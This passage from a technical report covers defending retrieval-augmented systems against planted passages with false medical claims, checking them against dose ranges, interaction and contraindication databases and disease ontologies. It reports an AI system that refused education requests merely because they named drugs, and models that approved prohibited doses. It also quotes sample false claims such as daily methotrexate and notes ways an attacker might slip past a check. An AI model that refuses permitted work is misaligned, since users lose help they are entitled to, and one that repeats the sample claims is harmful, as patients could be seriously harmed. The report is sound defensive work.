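A dose check needs a longer record, with the drug, indication (the disease being treated), route, amount, unit, frequency and duration. The check also needs the patient's age, weight, and kidney and liver function. The table below compares the false claim from the planted methotrexate passage with a reference entry.

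| Field | Planted claim | Reference entry |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Methotrexate | Methotrexate |
| Indication | Rheumatoid arthritis (from the sentence before) | Rheumatoid arthritis |
| Route | By mouth | By mouth |
| Amount and unit | 15 mg | 7.5–25 mg |
| Frequency | Every day | Once a week |
| Duration | Not stated | Long-term |
| Age | Adults | Adults |
| Weight | Not stated | Not needed |
| Kidney and liver function | Not stated | Normal (reduce the dose if impaired) |

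A dose limit can depend on how long the patient has taken the drug, which is easy to overlook. *Protocol for the PINCER trial*, which describes a study of prescribing errors, counts more than 200 mg of amiodarone a day as a problem only in patients who have taken it for at least a month. Doctors commonly start this heart drug at a higher dose, so a checker that ignored duration would flag correct advice about the first weeks.

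*A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that dose rules belong in ordinary database tables, because these handle numerical conditions such as "age over 65" efficiently. It uses a graph for interactions and allergies. But some graphs can attach properties to their entries, and *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such properties to filter doses by age. Either design can work if it keeps all the fields.

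### Where the ranges come from

Commercial suppliers such as First Databank sell dose ranges as structured data. The free alternatives are mostly labels, which give doses in prose. A methotrexate label from the MHRA, the UK medicines regulator, gives most doses by body weight or surface area, with an instruction to reduce them in patients with kidney or liver impairment. A program can't check a dose against that instruction without a numeric limit, so someone has to find or supply one.

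RxNorm lists drug strengths in a structured form, but a strength is only the amount of drug in one tablet or a given volume of liquid. The British National Formulary, a standard UK prescribing guide, advises doctors to prescribe methotrexate in a single tablet strength, usually 2.5 mg, according to *Trends and variation in unsafe prescribing of methotrexate*. A patient on 15 mg a week would take six 2.5 mg tablets at once. A checker that treated the strength as the recommended dose would flag this correct dose as six times too high.

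The World Health Organization's defined daily doses are units for measuring how much of a drug a population uses, although they can look like recommended doses. The WHO Collaborating Centre for Drug Statistics Methodology's *Definition and general considerations* defines each one as the assumed average daily maintenance dose for a drug's main use in adults. Doctors may rarely or never prescribe that exact amount, because it can be an average of several common doses. Even a syrup made mainly for children usually has the adult figure, and most cancer drugs have none. The figure is especially misleading for drugs taken weekly. People with arthritis should not take methotrexate daily, but a weekly dose of 15 mg averages about 2.1 mg a day.

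### Doing the calculation

1. Convert the amount to a standard unit. If the passage gives tablets or millilitres, multiply by the product's strength, which RxNorm can supply.
2. Calculate the single dose and the total per day or week.
3. Select the range for the drug, indication, route and patient group.
4. Compare the single dose, the total and the frequency with that range.

The planted methotrexate claim gives a dose of 15 mg a day, which is 105 mg a week, seven times the intended dose. In an assessment report on methotrexate, the EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, gives the usual range for rheumatoid arthritis as 7.5 to 25 mg a week. The claimed dose is more than four times the top of that range, so the check returns "contradicted".

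A check that applies one maximum dose to every use of methotrexate could miss the false claim. The same report describes cancer schedules with single doses of 100 to 1,000 mg per square metre of body surface, some of them given daily. An adult with a surface area of 1.8 square metres would receive at least 180 mg in one dose, which is more than the weekly total in the false claim.

Pooled limits are useful in hospitals. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that divides each drug's doses into "dosing regions". Doctors can override the region's suggested dose, but the software warns them if they enter a dose outside every region's limits for that drug. This guards against typing errors, such as a misplaced decimal point. Pooled limits could still miss a planted dose that is dangerous for one disease but within the range for another.

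If the passage doesn't name a disease, the software can take it from the user's question. If the question doesn't name one either, the software should report the dose as acceptable for cancer and excessive for arthritis, rather than choose a range arbitrarily.

Checking only the weekly total is also unsafe. A passage recommending 2.5 mg of methotrexate every day adds up to 17.5 mg a week, well within the arthritis range, but the schedule is wrong. A UK tablet label from the MHRA specifies one dose a week and warns that patients have died after mistakenly taking the recommended dose daily.

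The daily total can also be acceptable when a single dose is too large. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a Reddit question about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol (acetaminophen) twice a day. GPT-4o-mini approved it because the total matched a general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, even though each dose was twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

### Doses for children

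A planted passage might falsely claim that a one-year-old with a fever can take 500 mg of paracetamol every six hours. A common upper limit is 15 mg per kilogram per dose, or 150 mg for a 10 kg child, so the claimed dose is more than three times the limit. The daily total of 2,000 mg is also excessive. But both figures are within the adult limits that Kousar and colleagues give for one paracetamol product (1,000 mg at a time and 3,000 mg a day), so a checker without an age field would miss the error.

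Passages often give an age but no weight. The software can then use a low weight for that age, although this may cause false alarms for larger children. Some drugs have no well-established dose range for children. *Potential Drug-Related Problems in Pediatric Patients*, a study of Swedish pharmacies, found that high-dose warnings made up 30.3% of all alerts for children and attributed this to a lack of evidence-based recommendations for many drugs. A check should return "not covered" for these drugs rather than scale down the adult dose.

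### Doses for people with kidney disease

Gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, leaves the body through the kidneys. The US label gives a range of 900 to 3,600 mg a day for adults with good kidney function. When creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood, is between 15 and 29 mL per minute, the range is only 200 to 700 mg a day.

Suppose a planted passage recommends 600 mg three times a day for someone with a clearance of 20. The total of 1,800 mg is in the middle of the general range but more than two and a half times the maximum for this patient, so a check will catch the error only if it uses a range that depends on kidney function.

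PharmGraph-Auditor, a program by Zhu and colleagues, first looks for a rule that exactly matches the patient's profile. If there isn't one, it tries a broader rule, such as one for any kidney impairment, and finally falls back on the standard adult dose. This last step would be risky in a filter for planted passages. If the database had no kidney rule for gabapentin, the false dose would pass as a normal adult one. A filter should return "not covered" when the passage or question mentions a condition that the rule doesn't address.

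The program also reports an "information gap" when a rule depends on something missing from the patient's record. A RAG system needs this too, because an accurate passage can mislead a particular user. For example, the general dose range for gabapentin could harm someone whose question mentions severe kidney disease. When the software checks a document before storing it, there is no user question yet, so it should record which patients each dose applies to.

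### How well dose alerts work in hospitals

Hospitals have for years used software that checks prescriptions against dose ranges. The software receives the drug, dose and frequency in separate fields, which avoids much of the extraction problem, but it still misses many errors. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes one system that detected 54.1% of dosing errors, and 60.3% after the hospital customised its ranges. Customising helped most with doses that were too low, raising detection from 49.6% to 60.3%. A defence against planted passages needs lower limits as well as upper ones, because an attacker could recommend too little of an antibiotic.

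In some systems, most alerts are false alarms. The same review describes a comparison of medication alerts in which using laboratory results and other patient details raised precision from 12.2% to 23.3%, so about three in four alerts were still wrong. These figures cover more than dose alerts, but dose checks also need patient details.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that two Saudi hospitals generated 4,446,730 alerts for 5,114,310 medication orders, and staff overrode 95.2% of them. Almost 80% of the alerts were about duplicate drugs, and dose ranges were the next most common subject. A smaller rule set in *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* produced 18,666 alerts for 2,747,140 orders, and doctors overrode 15.0% of them. That is about 0.7 alerts per 100 orders, compared with 87 in the Saudi hospitals.

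The override rate in the Chinese results also varied by rule. Doctors overrode 0.4% of alerts about the daily dose of ambroxol, a drug that loosens mucus, but 98.3% of alerts about the amount of liquid for dissolving esomeprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid. Developers should therefore measure false alarms for each rule and correct or remove the worst rules.

An override doesn't prove that an alert was wrong, since a busy doctor may dismiss a valid warning. In *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, prescribers responded appropriately to dose alerts less often than to allergy or interaction alerts. The paper suggests that the software didn't account for weight, age, and kidney and liver function, so many of its dose alerts had little clinical value and staff learned to dismiss them all.

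A narrow rule can avoid some of these problems. The PINCER protocol includes a search for methotrexate prescriptions whose instructions lack the word "week" or "weekly". A similar rule could flag any passage that gives a methotrexate dose for arthritis without a weekly schedule. An attacker could defeat a word search by adding a sentence about weekly blood tests, so the rule should check the frequency field of the extracted dose instead.

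Document stores also contain passages that report doses without recommending them. A case report may describe a patient who took methotrexate daily by mistake, and an early trial may test unusually high doses. A prescribing system rarely has this problem, because every order is an instruction to give the drug. A passage checker needs another field to record whether the text recommends a dose or only reports it.

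### Extracting doses from labels

A developer without a commercial database has to turn the text of drug labels into dose rules. Zhu and colleagues tested a system for doing this on 100 drug documents, from which a senior pharmacist had extracted 2,951 table records and 923 graph relations by hand. A language model assigns each section to a specialised prompt, such as one for doses or one for interactions. The model must also save the sentence that each fact came from.

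Three language models extracted the table records, which include the doses, with F1 scores of 0.81 to 0.86. They did better on the graph relations, scoring 0.89 to 0.98. The best table result had a precision of 0.875, so about one in eight extracted records was wrong. A pharmacist should review the rules before anyone uses them for a safety check. This is more practical than reviewing passages, because there are far fewer labels than passages and labels change less often.

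Merck, a drug company, has tested software for the reverse task of checking a label against the underlying data. *ClinicalRAG*, a 2025 AAAI conference paper by Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, describes the system, which splits a label into statements, finds the relevant clinical trial tables, and uses a language model to compare the figures. The test used 68 figures from the label of Keytruda, a cancer drug, and 68 false ones that GPT-4 generated.

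The abstract reports 96.1% accuracy in internal validation, but the results table gives 92% when the system used one trial table per statement and 95% when it used three. With equal numbers of true and false figures, no whole number of correct answers out of 136 gives 96.1%, so the abstract's result may come from a different test.

The paper's "sensitivity" seems to mean the share of true figures that the system confirmed, since it rose from 0.84 to 0.96 when the system could use more tables. If so, the system rejected all the false figures when it used one table and 94% when it used three. GPT-4 with every table in its prompt rejected only about a third of them, so finding the right table first seems to matter a lot, although newer models may handle long prompts better.

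ClinicalRAG provides only indirect evidence for dose checking, because it tests whether a figure, such as the median age of trial participants, matches a table, not whether a dose is safe for a particular patient. The study also covered only one drug label.

### Language models as dose checkers

Kousar and colleagues' benchmark, DoseBench, suggests that language models can't reliably judge from a drug's label whether a dose is safe. It has 230 questions, mostly from Reddit, about whether an adult can take a particular dose of paracetamol or ibuprofen. Two annotators used the product labels to answer each question as yes, no or ambiguous, and agreed on 96.5% of them.

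Eight models scored between 44.8% and 62.2%, while answering "no" every time would score 49.6%. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the prohibited doses. Adding the label's dosing facts to the prompt made every model more accurate overall, but six of the eight became worse at identifying questions that lacked needed information. GPT-5.6-terra, for example, rose from 54.8% to 67.0% overall, but its score on these ambiguous questions fell from 78.6% to 66.7%. It approved 14.9% of prohibited doses both with and without the facts.

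The researchers also tested a program with fixed rules, which did badly too. It used text patterns to extract the drug, dose and timing, then applied the label's limits. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. Extraction is probably a large part of the problem, because the arithmetic is simple once the fields are correct. The same approach might work better on guidelines and articles, which tend to be more regular than Reddit posts. A sensible design is to have a language model fill in the dose record and ordinary code do the calculation.

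PharmGraph-Auditor similarly uses fixed code to write the database queries and a language model to write the final report. Zhu and colleagues tested it on the records of 100 hospital patients, checking each for problems with indications, doses, contraindications, special populations (such as people with kidney disease) and interactions. This gave 500 checks with 37 real problems. The counts in this table were calculated from the published percentages.

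| | Problems found (of 37) | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist working from memory | 17 | 0 | 100% | 45.9% |
| Hospital's existing rule system | 25 | 23 | 52.1% | 67.6% |
| PharmGraph-Auditor | 26 | 9 | 74.3% | 70.3% |

The new system found only one more problem than the old one, so its main advantage was fewer false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless items, compared with 5% for the old system. But if only 1% of items were harmful, the same error rates would give the new system a precision of about 27%.

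The comparison may also favour the new system, because the same pharmacist compiled the list of real problems by reviewing the records again with the help of PharmGraph-Auditor's own knowledge base. If that knowledge base lacked a dose limit, both the pharmacist and the program could have missed the error. Precision for dose problems was perfect or nearly perfect, but there were only 37 problems across five categories, so there can't have been many dose errors.

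Other tests of language models on prescriptions have been discouraging. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* used 91 error scenarios from 16 specialties. A pharmacist working with a model that could retrieve reference documents did best, but with a precision of only 0.57 and a recall of 0.61. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* compared five models on questions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition. The models were good at spotting a wrong route or dosage form but missed many other errors, especially in children's medicine and cancer care. This may be partly because doses in both fields often depend on weight or body surface area.

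### Tests with deliberately false doses

No published study appears to have tested a dose check on planted passages. The closest experiments insert false doses into prescriptions or model answers.

Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write more than 1,000 prescriptions that broke the rules in drugs' package inserts. PharmGraph-Auditor had a recall of 95.0% and a precision of 79.2%. When a language model received the whole insert instead of the selected rules, recall fell to 76.5% and precision to 57.6%. The errors included wrong doses, but the paper only reports results for all error types combined. Every error contradicted something in an insert, so the test provides little evidence of how the system handles gaps in its reference source.

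Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single errors into a model's answers to health questions and tested whether a checker could find them. The checker split each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one. The test used 380 pairs of original and altered answers that an ordinary grading system had scored the same. The checker isolated the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of the altered answers and flagged it in 87.5% of those, or about 78% overall. Wrong doses were among the errors it detected best.

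But the checker also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified the originals. If the original answers were all correct, and 1% of answers contained an inserted error, the checker would correctly flag about 8 of 1,000 answers and wrongly flag about 547. It relied on search results, so a curated table of dose ranges might produce fewer false alarms. Search results can also include false pages, which would give an attacker another way to get a planted dose accepted.

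## Checking drug interactions and contraindications

A dose check concerns one drug, an interaction check concerns a pair of drugs, and a contraindication check concerns a drug and something about the patient, such as pregnancy or kidney disease. A planted passage about an interaction or contraindication can deny a real danger or invent one. The methotrexate passage denies two real dangers by claiming that Bactrim can be added without monitoring and that methotrexate is suitable during pregnancy. An invented danger might be "People with arthritis must never take folic acid with methotrexate". Doctors often prescribe folic acid alongside methotrexate to reduce its side effects, so a patient who believed this false claim could lose that protection.

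### Denied dangers and invented dangers

Databases are much better at exposing claims that deny a real danger than claims that invent one. They mostly list pairs that interact, so an entry contradicts a claim that the pair is safe. An invented danger usually has no entry, but a missing entry could mean that the pair is harmless, that nobody has studied it, or that the database leaves out one of the drugs, so the check should return "not covered".

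A checker should first confirm that the database includes both drugs. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* looked up psychiatric drugs in three databases and found that Drugs.com, a free website, did not index 43 of them. Software that reported "no interaction found" for one of those drugs would give a false impression of safety.

Some databases record negative findings. Lexicomp, a commercial product, grades drug pairs from A to X, and *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility* defines A as "no known interaction". An A grade is some evidence that a claimed interaction is invented, but it only shows that nobody has demonstrated one. Drugs.com has an "unknown" category for pairs it has no information on, and a checker should treat these pairs as "not covered".

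An attacker can also exaggerate a real interaction. Suppose a planted passage claims that levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, is deadly with pantoprazole, which reduces stomach acid. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* (Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) lists this pair as moderate in Micromedex and Drugs.com, with advice to monitor the patient, and as minor in Lexicomp, with no action needed. A lookup that checked only whether the drugs interact would return "supported" for the planted claim, so the check has to compare severity as well.

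### Looking up the Bactrim claim

A plain "interacts with" triple lets the Bactrim claim pass, because the claim concerns monitoring, not whether an interaction exists. A fuller lookup has four steps:

1. Replace "Bactrim" with trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole, and look up each with methotrexate, in either order.
2. Look up the classes that each drug belongs to, such as sulfonamide antibiotics.
3. Select the entry that fits the dose and route in the passage.
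4. Compare the entry's severity grade and advice with the claim.

The first step depends on good entity linking. *MixRx* (2026) describes interaction tables as fully accurate only when the input is perfect, and a lookup may return nothing for a misspelt or slang name.

The second step is necessary because many sources state interactions for whole classes. Fung (2017), in *Medical Terminologies in Action*, describes a program that extracted interactions from drug labels. It found only 59 of 360 high-priority pairs, mainly because the labels named classes instead of individual drugs. Software can apply a class's entry to all its members, but this can overgeneralize. Drugs in one class can differ in how the body processes them, and so in their risk, as Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues (2022) note in *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources*.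 An entry for the drug itself is therefore better evidence than one inherited from its class.

Route matters because trimethoprim also comes in eye drops, from which very little should reach the blood. A check that used only ingredient names could wrongly mark as contradicted a passage that allowed the drops during methotrexate treatment. Dose can also change the severity of an interaction, so some databases give the same pair of drugs several severity grades.

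In the last step, an entry contradicts the planted claim if it advises doctors to avoid the combination or monitor blood counts. But an entry may contain no advice. Kontsioti and colleagues found that the British National Formulary (BNF) gave none for 56% of the interactions it shared with two other sources. When advice is missing, the checker could use the severity grade, since a severe interaction probably needs monitoring.

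Sometimes one of the two interacting drugs appears only in the user's question. A passage may correctly recommend Bactrim for a urinary infection but still endanger a user who takes methotrexate, which the passage doesn't mention. The software can detect this interaction only after retrieval, when it has both the passage and the question.

### How many interactions the databases share

Kontsioti and colleagues compared the BNF, the French regulator's *Thesaurus* and Micromedex. They converted the drug names to RxNorm ingredients and found 121,351 interacting pairs, of which only 6,970 were in all three sources. The sources disagree partly because they cover different drugs. The BNF and *Thesaurus* include only medicines licensed in the UK and France respectively, while Micromedex covers almost twice as many ingredients as either. But even among drugs that all three cover, most interacting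 pairs were in only one source.

That study's data is from 2018 and 2019. Shareef and colleagues ran a smaller, more recent comparison with 130 prescriptions that each included an anticoagulant (a drug that reduces clotting), from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* compared Drugs.com with two other databases, Stockley's and MediQ. The main evidence on the knowledge bases that American hospitals buy is still *Comparison of three commercial knowledge bases for detection of drug-drug interactions* (2017), in which Fung, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues counted pairs of specific drug products, including their strength and form.

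| Comparison | Sources | Interacting pairs | In at least two sources | In all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kontsioti and colleagues, all drugs | BNF, *Thesaurus*, Micromedex | 121,351 | 22% | 6% |
| Kontsioti and colleagues, drugs in all three sources | BNF, *Thesaurus*, Micromedex | 44,719 | 44% | 16% |
| Fung and colleagues | First Databank, Micromedex, Multum | 8.6 million | 21% | 5% |
| Shareef and colleagues | Micromedex, Lexicomp, Drugs.com | 1,143 | 30% | 9% |
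| *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* | Stockley's, Drugs.com, MediQ | 1,684 | 47% | 19% |

Some of the percentages in the "at least two" column are arithmetic from the published counts.

The commercial databases overlap more when compared by drug class than by ingredient. According to Fung's report, all three shared 48.5% of interactions between classes but only 8.7% of those between ingredients. The suppliers often agree on a rule but disagree about which drugs it applies to. One example is the group of drugs that prolong the QT interval, changing the heart's electrical activity in a way that can lead to a dangerous rhythm.

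Free sources seem to cover fewer critical interactions. In *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider (2015) tested DrugBank and NDF-RT, the predecessor of MED-RT, on 360 critical interactions. Each covered about 60%, compared with 91% for Multum. This suggests that a check built only on free data could miss many critical interactions, but both free sources have changed since then, so a developer should repeat the test before relying on either.

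The commercial databases did much better on a similar list of high-priority interactions from a US government office. The list has 15 rules, which expand to 1,027 ingredient pairs. First Databank lacked 106, Micromedex 122 and Multum 105, mostly because of old database versions or drugs no longer on the market. After Fung allowed for these and for errors in matching names, each database covered at least 98.7% of the list.

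Sources therefore agree far more on the most dangerous pairs than on pairs overall. Kontsioti and colleagues also found that pairs graded critical were more likely to appear in several sources. But there were worrying exceptions. Micromedex had no entry for tadalafil, an erectile dysfunction drug, with voriconazole, an antifungal that raises tadalafil levels in the body. The BNF had none for flecainide with propafenone, which both treat abnormal heart rhythms.

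### How severity grades differ

Micromedex and the BNF grade interactions on different scales. Micromedex uses "contraindicated", "major", "moderate" and "minor". The BNF uses "severe", "moderate", "mild" and "unknown", with "unknown" for predicted interactions whose outcome nobody can yet estimate. Converting both scales to the numbers 1 to 4 would be a mistake, because it would make "unknown" the least serious grade, and about 65% of the BNF's interactions had that grade.

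Of the 6,970 drug pairs that all three sources listed, Micromedex gave 82% a critical grade, *Thesaurus* 52% and the BNF 43%. Only 25% got a critical grade from all three. The BNF rated the combination of the antidepressant paroxetine and the painkiller tramadol "severe" and Micromedex rated it "major", but the 2019 edition of *Thesaurus* gave it the lowest grade. The French regulator raised the grade to "not recommended" the next year.

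In the anticoagulant study, all three databases gave the same grade to 39 of the 107 pairs they had in common. The kappa statistic was 0.16, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Micromedex rated 65 of the 107 as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17.

Other studies found closer agreement. Fung reports that when two of the commercial databases listed the same pair, their grades matched about 60% of the time. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* reports a 37% match rate for Micromedex and Drugs.com, but this seems to count a pair as a mismatch when only one database lists it. The two databases listed 724 and 1,122 pairs, with 1,285 different pairs between them, so they must have shared 561. If 481 of those had the same grade, the match rate among shared pairs was 86%.

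Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial suppliers include too many interactions to avoid legal liability for leaving one out, which may partly explain the differences. It would be more objective to grade interactions by the measured change in a patient's exposure to one drug when they take the other. Diadkina (2025), in *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions*, combined 191,541 DrugBank descriptions with 3,779 measured interactions from FDA labels, but only 1,803 pairs were in both, so for most pairs a checker will have to rely on an editor's judgement.

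### One source, a majority or all sources

The best voting rule depends on whether the passage denies or asserts a danger. In the comparison of the BNF, *Thesaurus* and Micromedex, a checker that required all three sources to list an interaction before contradicting a claim of safety could contradict denials of only 6% of the listed interactions. Requiring two sources would raise this to 22%, and requiring only one would raise it to 100%.

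These figures weight trivial and deadly interactions equally. The three commercial databases lack 106, 122 and 105 of the 1,027 pairs on the high-priority list. Even if no two databases lack the same pair, all three share 694 pairs, or 68%. After Fung's corrections, they share at least 97%. With current data and careful name matching, even the strictest rule would catch a denial of almost any interaction on this list.

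The one-source rule, which treats a drug pair as unsafe if any one database grades the interaction as major, produces more false alarms. Micromedex grades the interaction between atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and the anticoagulant dabigatran as major and lists the combination as one to avoid, whereas Lexicomp and Drugs.com grade it as minor, with no action needed. A passage describing the combination as acceptable would fail a one-source check but pass a majority check. In the anticoagulant study, at least 65 of the 107 shared pairs would count as unsafe under the one-source rule, compared with only 10 if all three databases had to grade the interaction as major.

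The databases also differ in how many hospital alerts they would generate. Fung and colleagues applied them to 14 million prescriptions. Contraindicated and major interactions alone would have generated 25 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions with First Databank, 84 with Multum and 145 with Micromedex. The high-priority list would have generated three. A passage check should raise fewer alerts than a prescription check, because it only needs to act when a passage describes a listed pair as safe, not whenever two drugs appear together.

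A checker should mark a claim that a combination is dangerous as "supported" if one reputable source lists it with a similar severity grade. If the checker required all sources to list the warning, it would find most true warnings unsupported, and a system that discarded unsupported claims would remove them. The checker should mark the claim as "contradicted" only if a source explicitly states that the combination is acceptable.

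Votes should also come from independent sources. *Potential drug-drug interactions of antiretrovirals and antimicrobials detected by three databases* explains that Drugs.com draws on Multum, Micromedex and Lexicomp, among others, so counting Drugs.com and Micromedex as two votes may count the same entry twice. But the overlap is incomplete. In the anticoagulant study, Drugs.com listed only 153 of the 414 pairs that Micromedex listed. A source that doesn't cover both drugs should not be counted.

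A reasonable starting rule is to flag a claim of safety when any current, curated source grades the pair as contraindicated or major, and to require two independent sources for lower grades. The atorvastatin example shows that this rule will still flag some acceptable advice, so a developer should test it on ordinary passages before using it to discard any.

### Looking up the pregnancy claim

The triple "methotrexate, contraindicated with, pregnancy" is enough to refute the planted claim that methotrexate is suitable in pregnancy when the drug is used for rheumatoid arthritis, but it is too broad for some other uses. US labels limit this contraindication to diseases other than cancer, because treating a pregnant woman's cancer may justify the risk. Doctors also use methotrexate to end an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and cannot survive. If the ontology makes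 ectopic pregnancy a subtype of pregnancy, the triple would contradict a correct passage about this treatment.

The same example shows why off-label use and contraindication need separate fields. In the United States, ectopic pregnancy is an off-label use of methotrexate, but that doesn't make the drug dangerous for that use. A missing indication therefore would not support a planted passage that might claim doctors must not use methotrexate for ectopic pregnancy because the label doesn't list it.

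Other contraindications depend on the stage of pregnancy. Labels commonly rule out ibuprofen in the last three months but advise caution earlier. The stage may have to come from the user's question, like the disease in a dose check.

An absolute contraindication rules out a drug under the stated conditions, while a relative one allows it if the benefit outweighs the risk. A passage that recommends a drug "with caution" therefore contradicts an absolute contraindication but is consistent with a relative one. South Korea's public safety tables have two grades for pregnancy. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (Bang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) treats both grades as contraindications in its test. This allows yes-or-no answers, but a checker that did the same could mark correct advice about exceptional use of a grade 2 drug as an error.

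Zhu and colleagues store contraindications in the same kind of table as doses, but check allergies in their graph. If a patient is allergic to sulfonamide antibiotics, the software goes from Bactrim to its ingredient sulfamethoxazole and then to that drug class, so no single entry has to name both Bactrim and the allergy.

Countries can also have different rules. In 2013, European regulators advised against using codeine as a painkiller for children under 12, but the FDA did not make this a contraindication until 2017. Between those years, the correct result for a passage about codeine could depend on the user's country. A majority vote would be a poor way to decide, because foreign labels could outnumber the one that applies. The system should store the country with each entry and use the user's country if it is known. If the country is unknown, the system should report the disagreement.

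### Combinations of three or more drugs

A table of drug pairs can't capture the danger of taking three drugs together. Doctors worry about combining an ACE inhibitor (a blood pressure drug), a diuretic and an anti-inflammatory painkiller such as ibuprofen, because together they can cause sudden kidney failure. A planted passage could recommend all three. A checker would split the claim into three pairs, each of which might be graded only moderate, with advice to monitor. A system that acted only on major interactions would then accept the passage.

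Adding every triple to the table is impractical because 1,000 drugs form about 166 million triples, compared with 499,500 pairs. Patients in the anticoagulant study took about nine drugs on average, and nine drugs form 36 pairs and 84 triples.

It is more practical to record which drugs share a harmful effect, such as bleeding, kidney damage or QT prolongation, and count how many drugs with the same effect a passage recommends together. The high-priority list already has a rule for two QT-prolonging drugs. A developer could write similar rules for three drugs that strain the kidneys, but the results would depend on which drugs belong to each group, and databases disagree about this. This method would also miss triples whose drugs interact in less obvious ways, and the checker should label those "not covered" even when every pair looks safe.

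### Language models that use the databases

Bang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o mini could answer questions correctly when given access to the official Korean tables. They asked it whether young children or pregnant women could take particular drugs, and whether people could take two drugs together.

| Type of contraindication | Accuracy with the tables |
|---|---|
| Age | 94% |
| Pregnancy | 87% |
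| Drug combinations | 89% |

Without the tables, accuracy was between 49% and 57%, so the improvement was large. But the researchers wrote the questions from the same tables, and about one in nine answers about combinations was still wrong. The system searched for entries by similarity of meaning and by keywords. Searching by exact identifier would probably work better, since the entry for a similar drug is useless.

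The precision of these results is unclear because the abstract reports 300 question–answer pairs and the methods section reports 3,000. The margin of error for the combination result would be about six percentage points either way with 100 questions per category, or about two with 1,000.

The test also counted a drug missing from the tables as "not contraindicated". This makes sense for the question "Do the official tables prohibit this?", but not for "Is this safe?". In a filter, the same rule would let through claims that wrongly deny a contraindication, as reversing negated claims does.

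Questions written from a table also tend to state the risk plainly. In *RxSafeBench*, Argha, Alinejad-Rokny and Yang (2025) placed risks from a database of 6,725 contraindications and 28,781 interactions in simulated consultations. The models had especially high difficulty detecting risks that the conversation only implied. A planted passage can also imply a risk without stating it, for example by referring to "your weekly arthritis tablet" instead of naming methotrexate.

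*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) has a useful design for testing such systems. Its 3,200 items include questions about whether a drug is contraindicated for a hospital patient, with facts from a knowledge graph in the prompt. Each question with the answer "yes" is paired with a "no" question that has the same patient record but a different drug, so a model can't do well by assuming that very ill patients shouldn't take anything. A test of planted passages could likewise pair one true and one false claim about each patient.

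Tests that use one database as the answer key count every disagreement as the model's error, even when another database would agree with the model. For example, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, compared ChatGPT-5 with UpToDate's interaction checker on intensive care patients. The choice of database could have a large effect on scores. If Lexicomp were the answer key for the anticoagulant prescriptions, Micromedex would have a recall of 40% and a precision of 57%.

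More elaborate systems let a model choose among many tools. TxAgent has 211 tools, including ones for interactions and contraindications, according to the review *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026). The review concludes that evidence of better medication safety in practice remains limited.

One difficulty is deciding when to run the check. *MDIA* (2026), a system of several cooperating models, compares the drugs in a writing task with the patient's condition before it writes the text. In one example, the source text recommends loperamide for diarrhoea and paracetamol for a fever of 38.5 °C. Each recommendation can look reasonable alone, but loperamide is contraindicated when diarrhoea comes with a fever. A passage check that examined one claim at a time would miss the contraindication.

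When the developers extended the check from writing tasks to every task, the system's overall score fell by 13.8 percentage points in a trial with 50 samples. The system refused too many requests for education and corrections of misinformation just because they mentioned drug names. The sample was small, but a filter for retrieved passages could easily make the same mistake and discard articles that warn about a dangerous combination. The filter should act on what a passage recommends or denies, not on whether it names two drugs.

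## Checking links between diseases, symptoms and tests

The last false claim in the methotrexate passage is that a negative rheumatoid factor (RF) rules out rheumatoid arthritis. A graph can confirm a link between the test and the disease, but the claim depends on how many people with the disease test negative, and a plain link doesn't include that number.

### What a disease ontology records

The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) often records how common a finding is among people with a disease. Its guide to the file that holds these records, *phenotype.hpoa*, gives an example in which 113 of 146 people with Marfan syndrome, an inherited connective tissue disorder, had an unusually deep hip socket. The other 33 did not, so the entry contradicts any passage claiming that a normal hip socket rules out Marfan syndrome.

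In *Revisiting Minamata disease through computational phenotypic similarity analysis*, Marchi, Boldi and colleagues (2026) counted 251,841 links between 12,622 diseases and abnormal findings in the August 2024 file. About 79% of the links had a frequency, given as a fraction, a percentage or a range such as "occasional" (5–29%). To measure how similar diseases are, the researchers treated each missing frequency as 50%. A checker should leave missing frequencies blank, because an invented figure could contradict a true passage.

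Even a recorded frequency may have little evidence behind it. The Monarch Initiative's *Frequency Qualifier Evidence Guidelines*, written for its own disease records, warn that most evidence shows only that a finding occurs in a disease, and that curators routinely add labels such as "frequent" without a numerical source. Samples can also be tiny. The Monarch Initiative gives the example of ReNU syndrome, a rare genetic disorder, in which all 16 patients had delayed development, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 79%. The entry therefore can't rule out the syndrome in a child with normal development.

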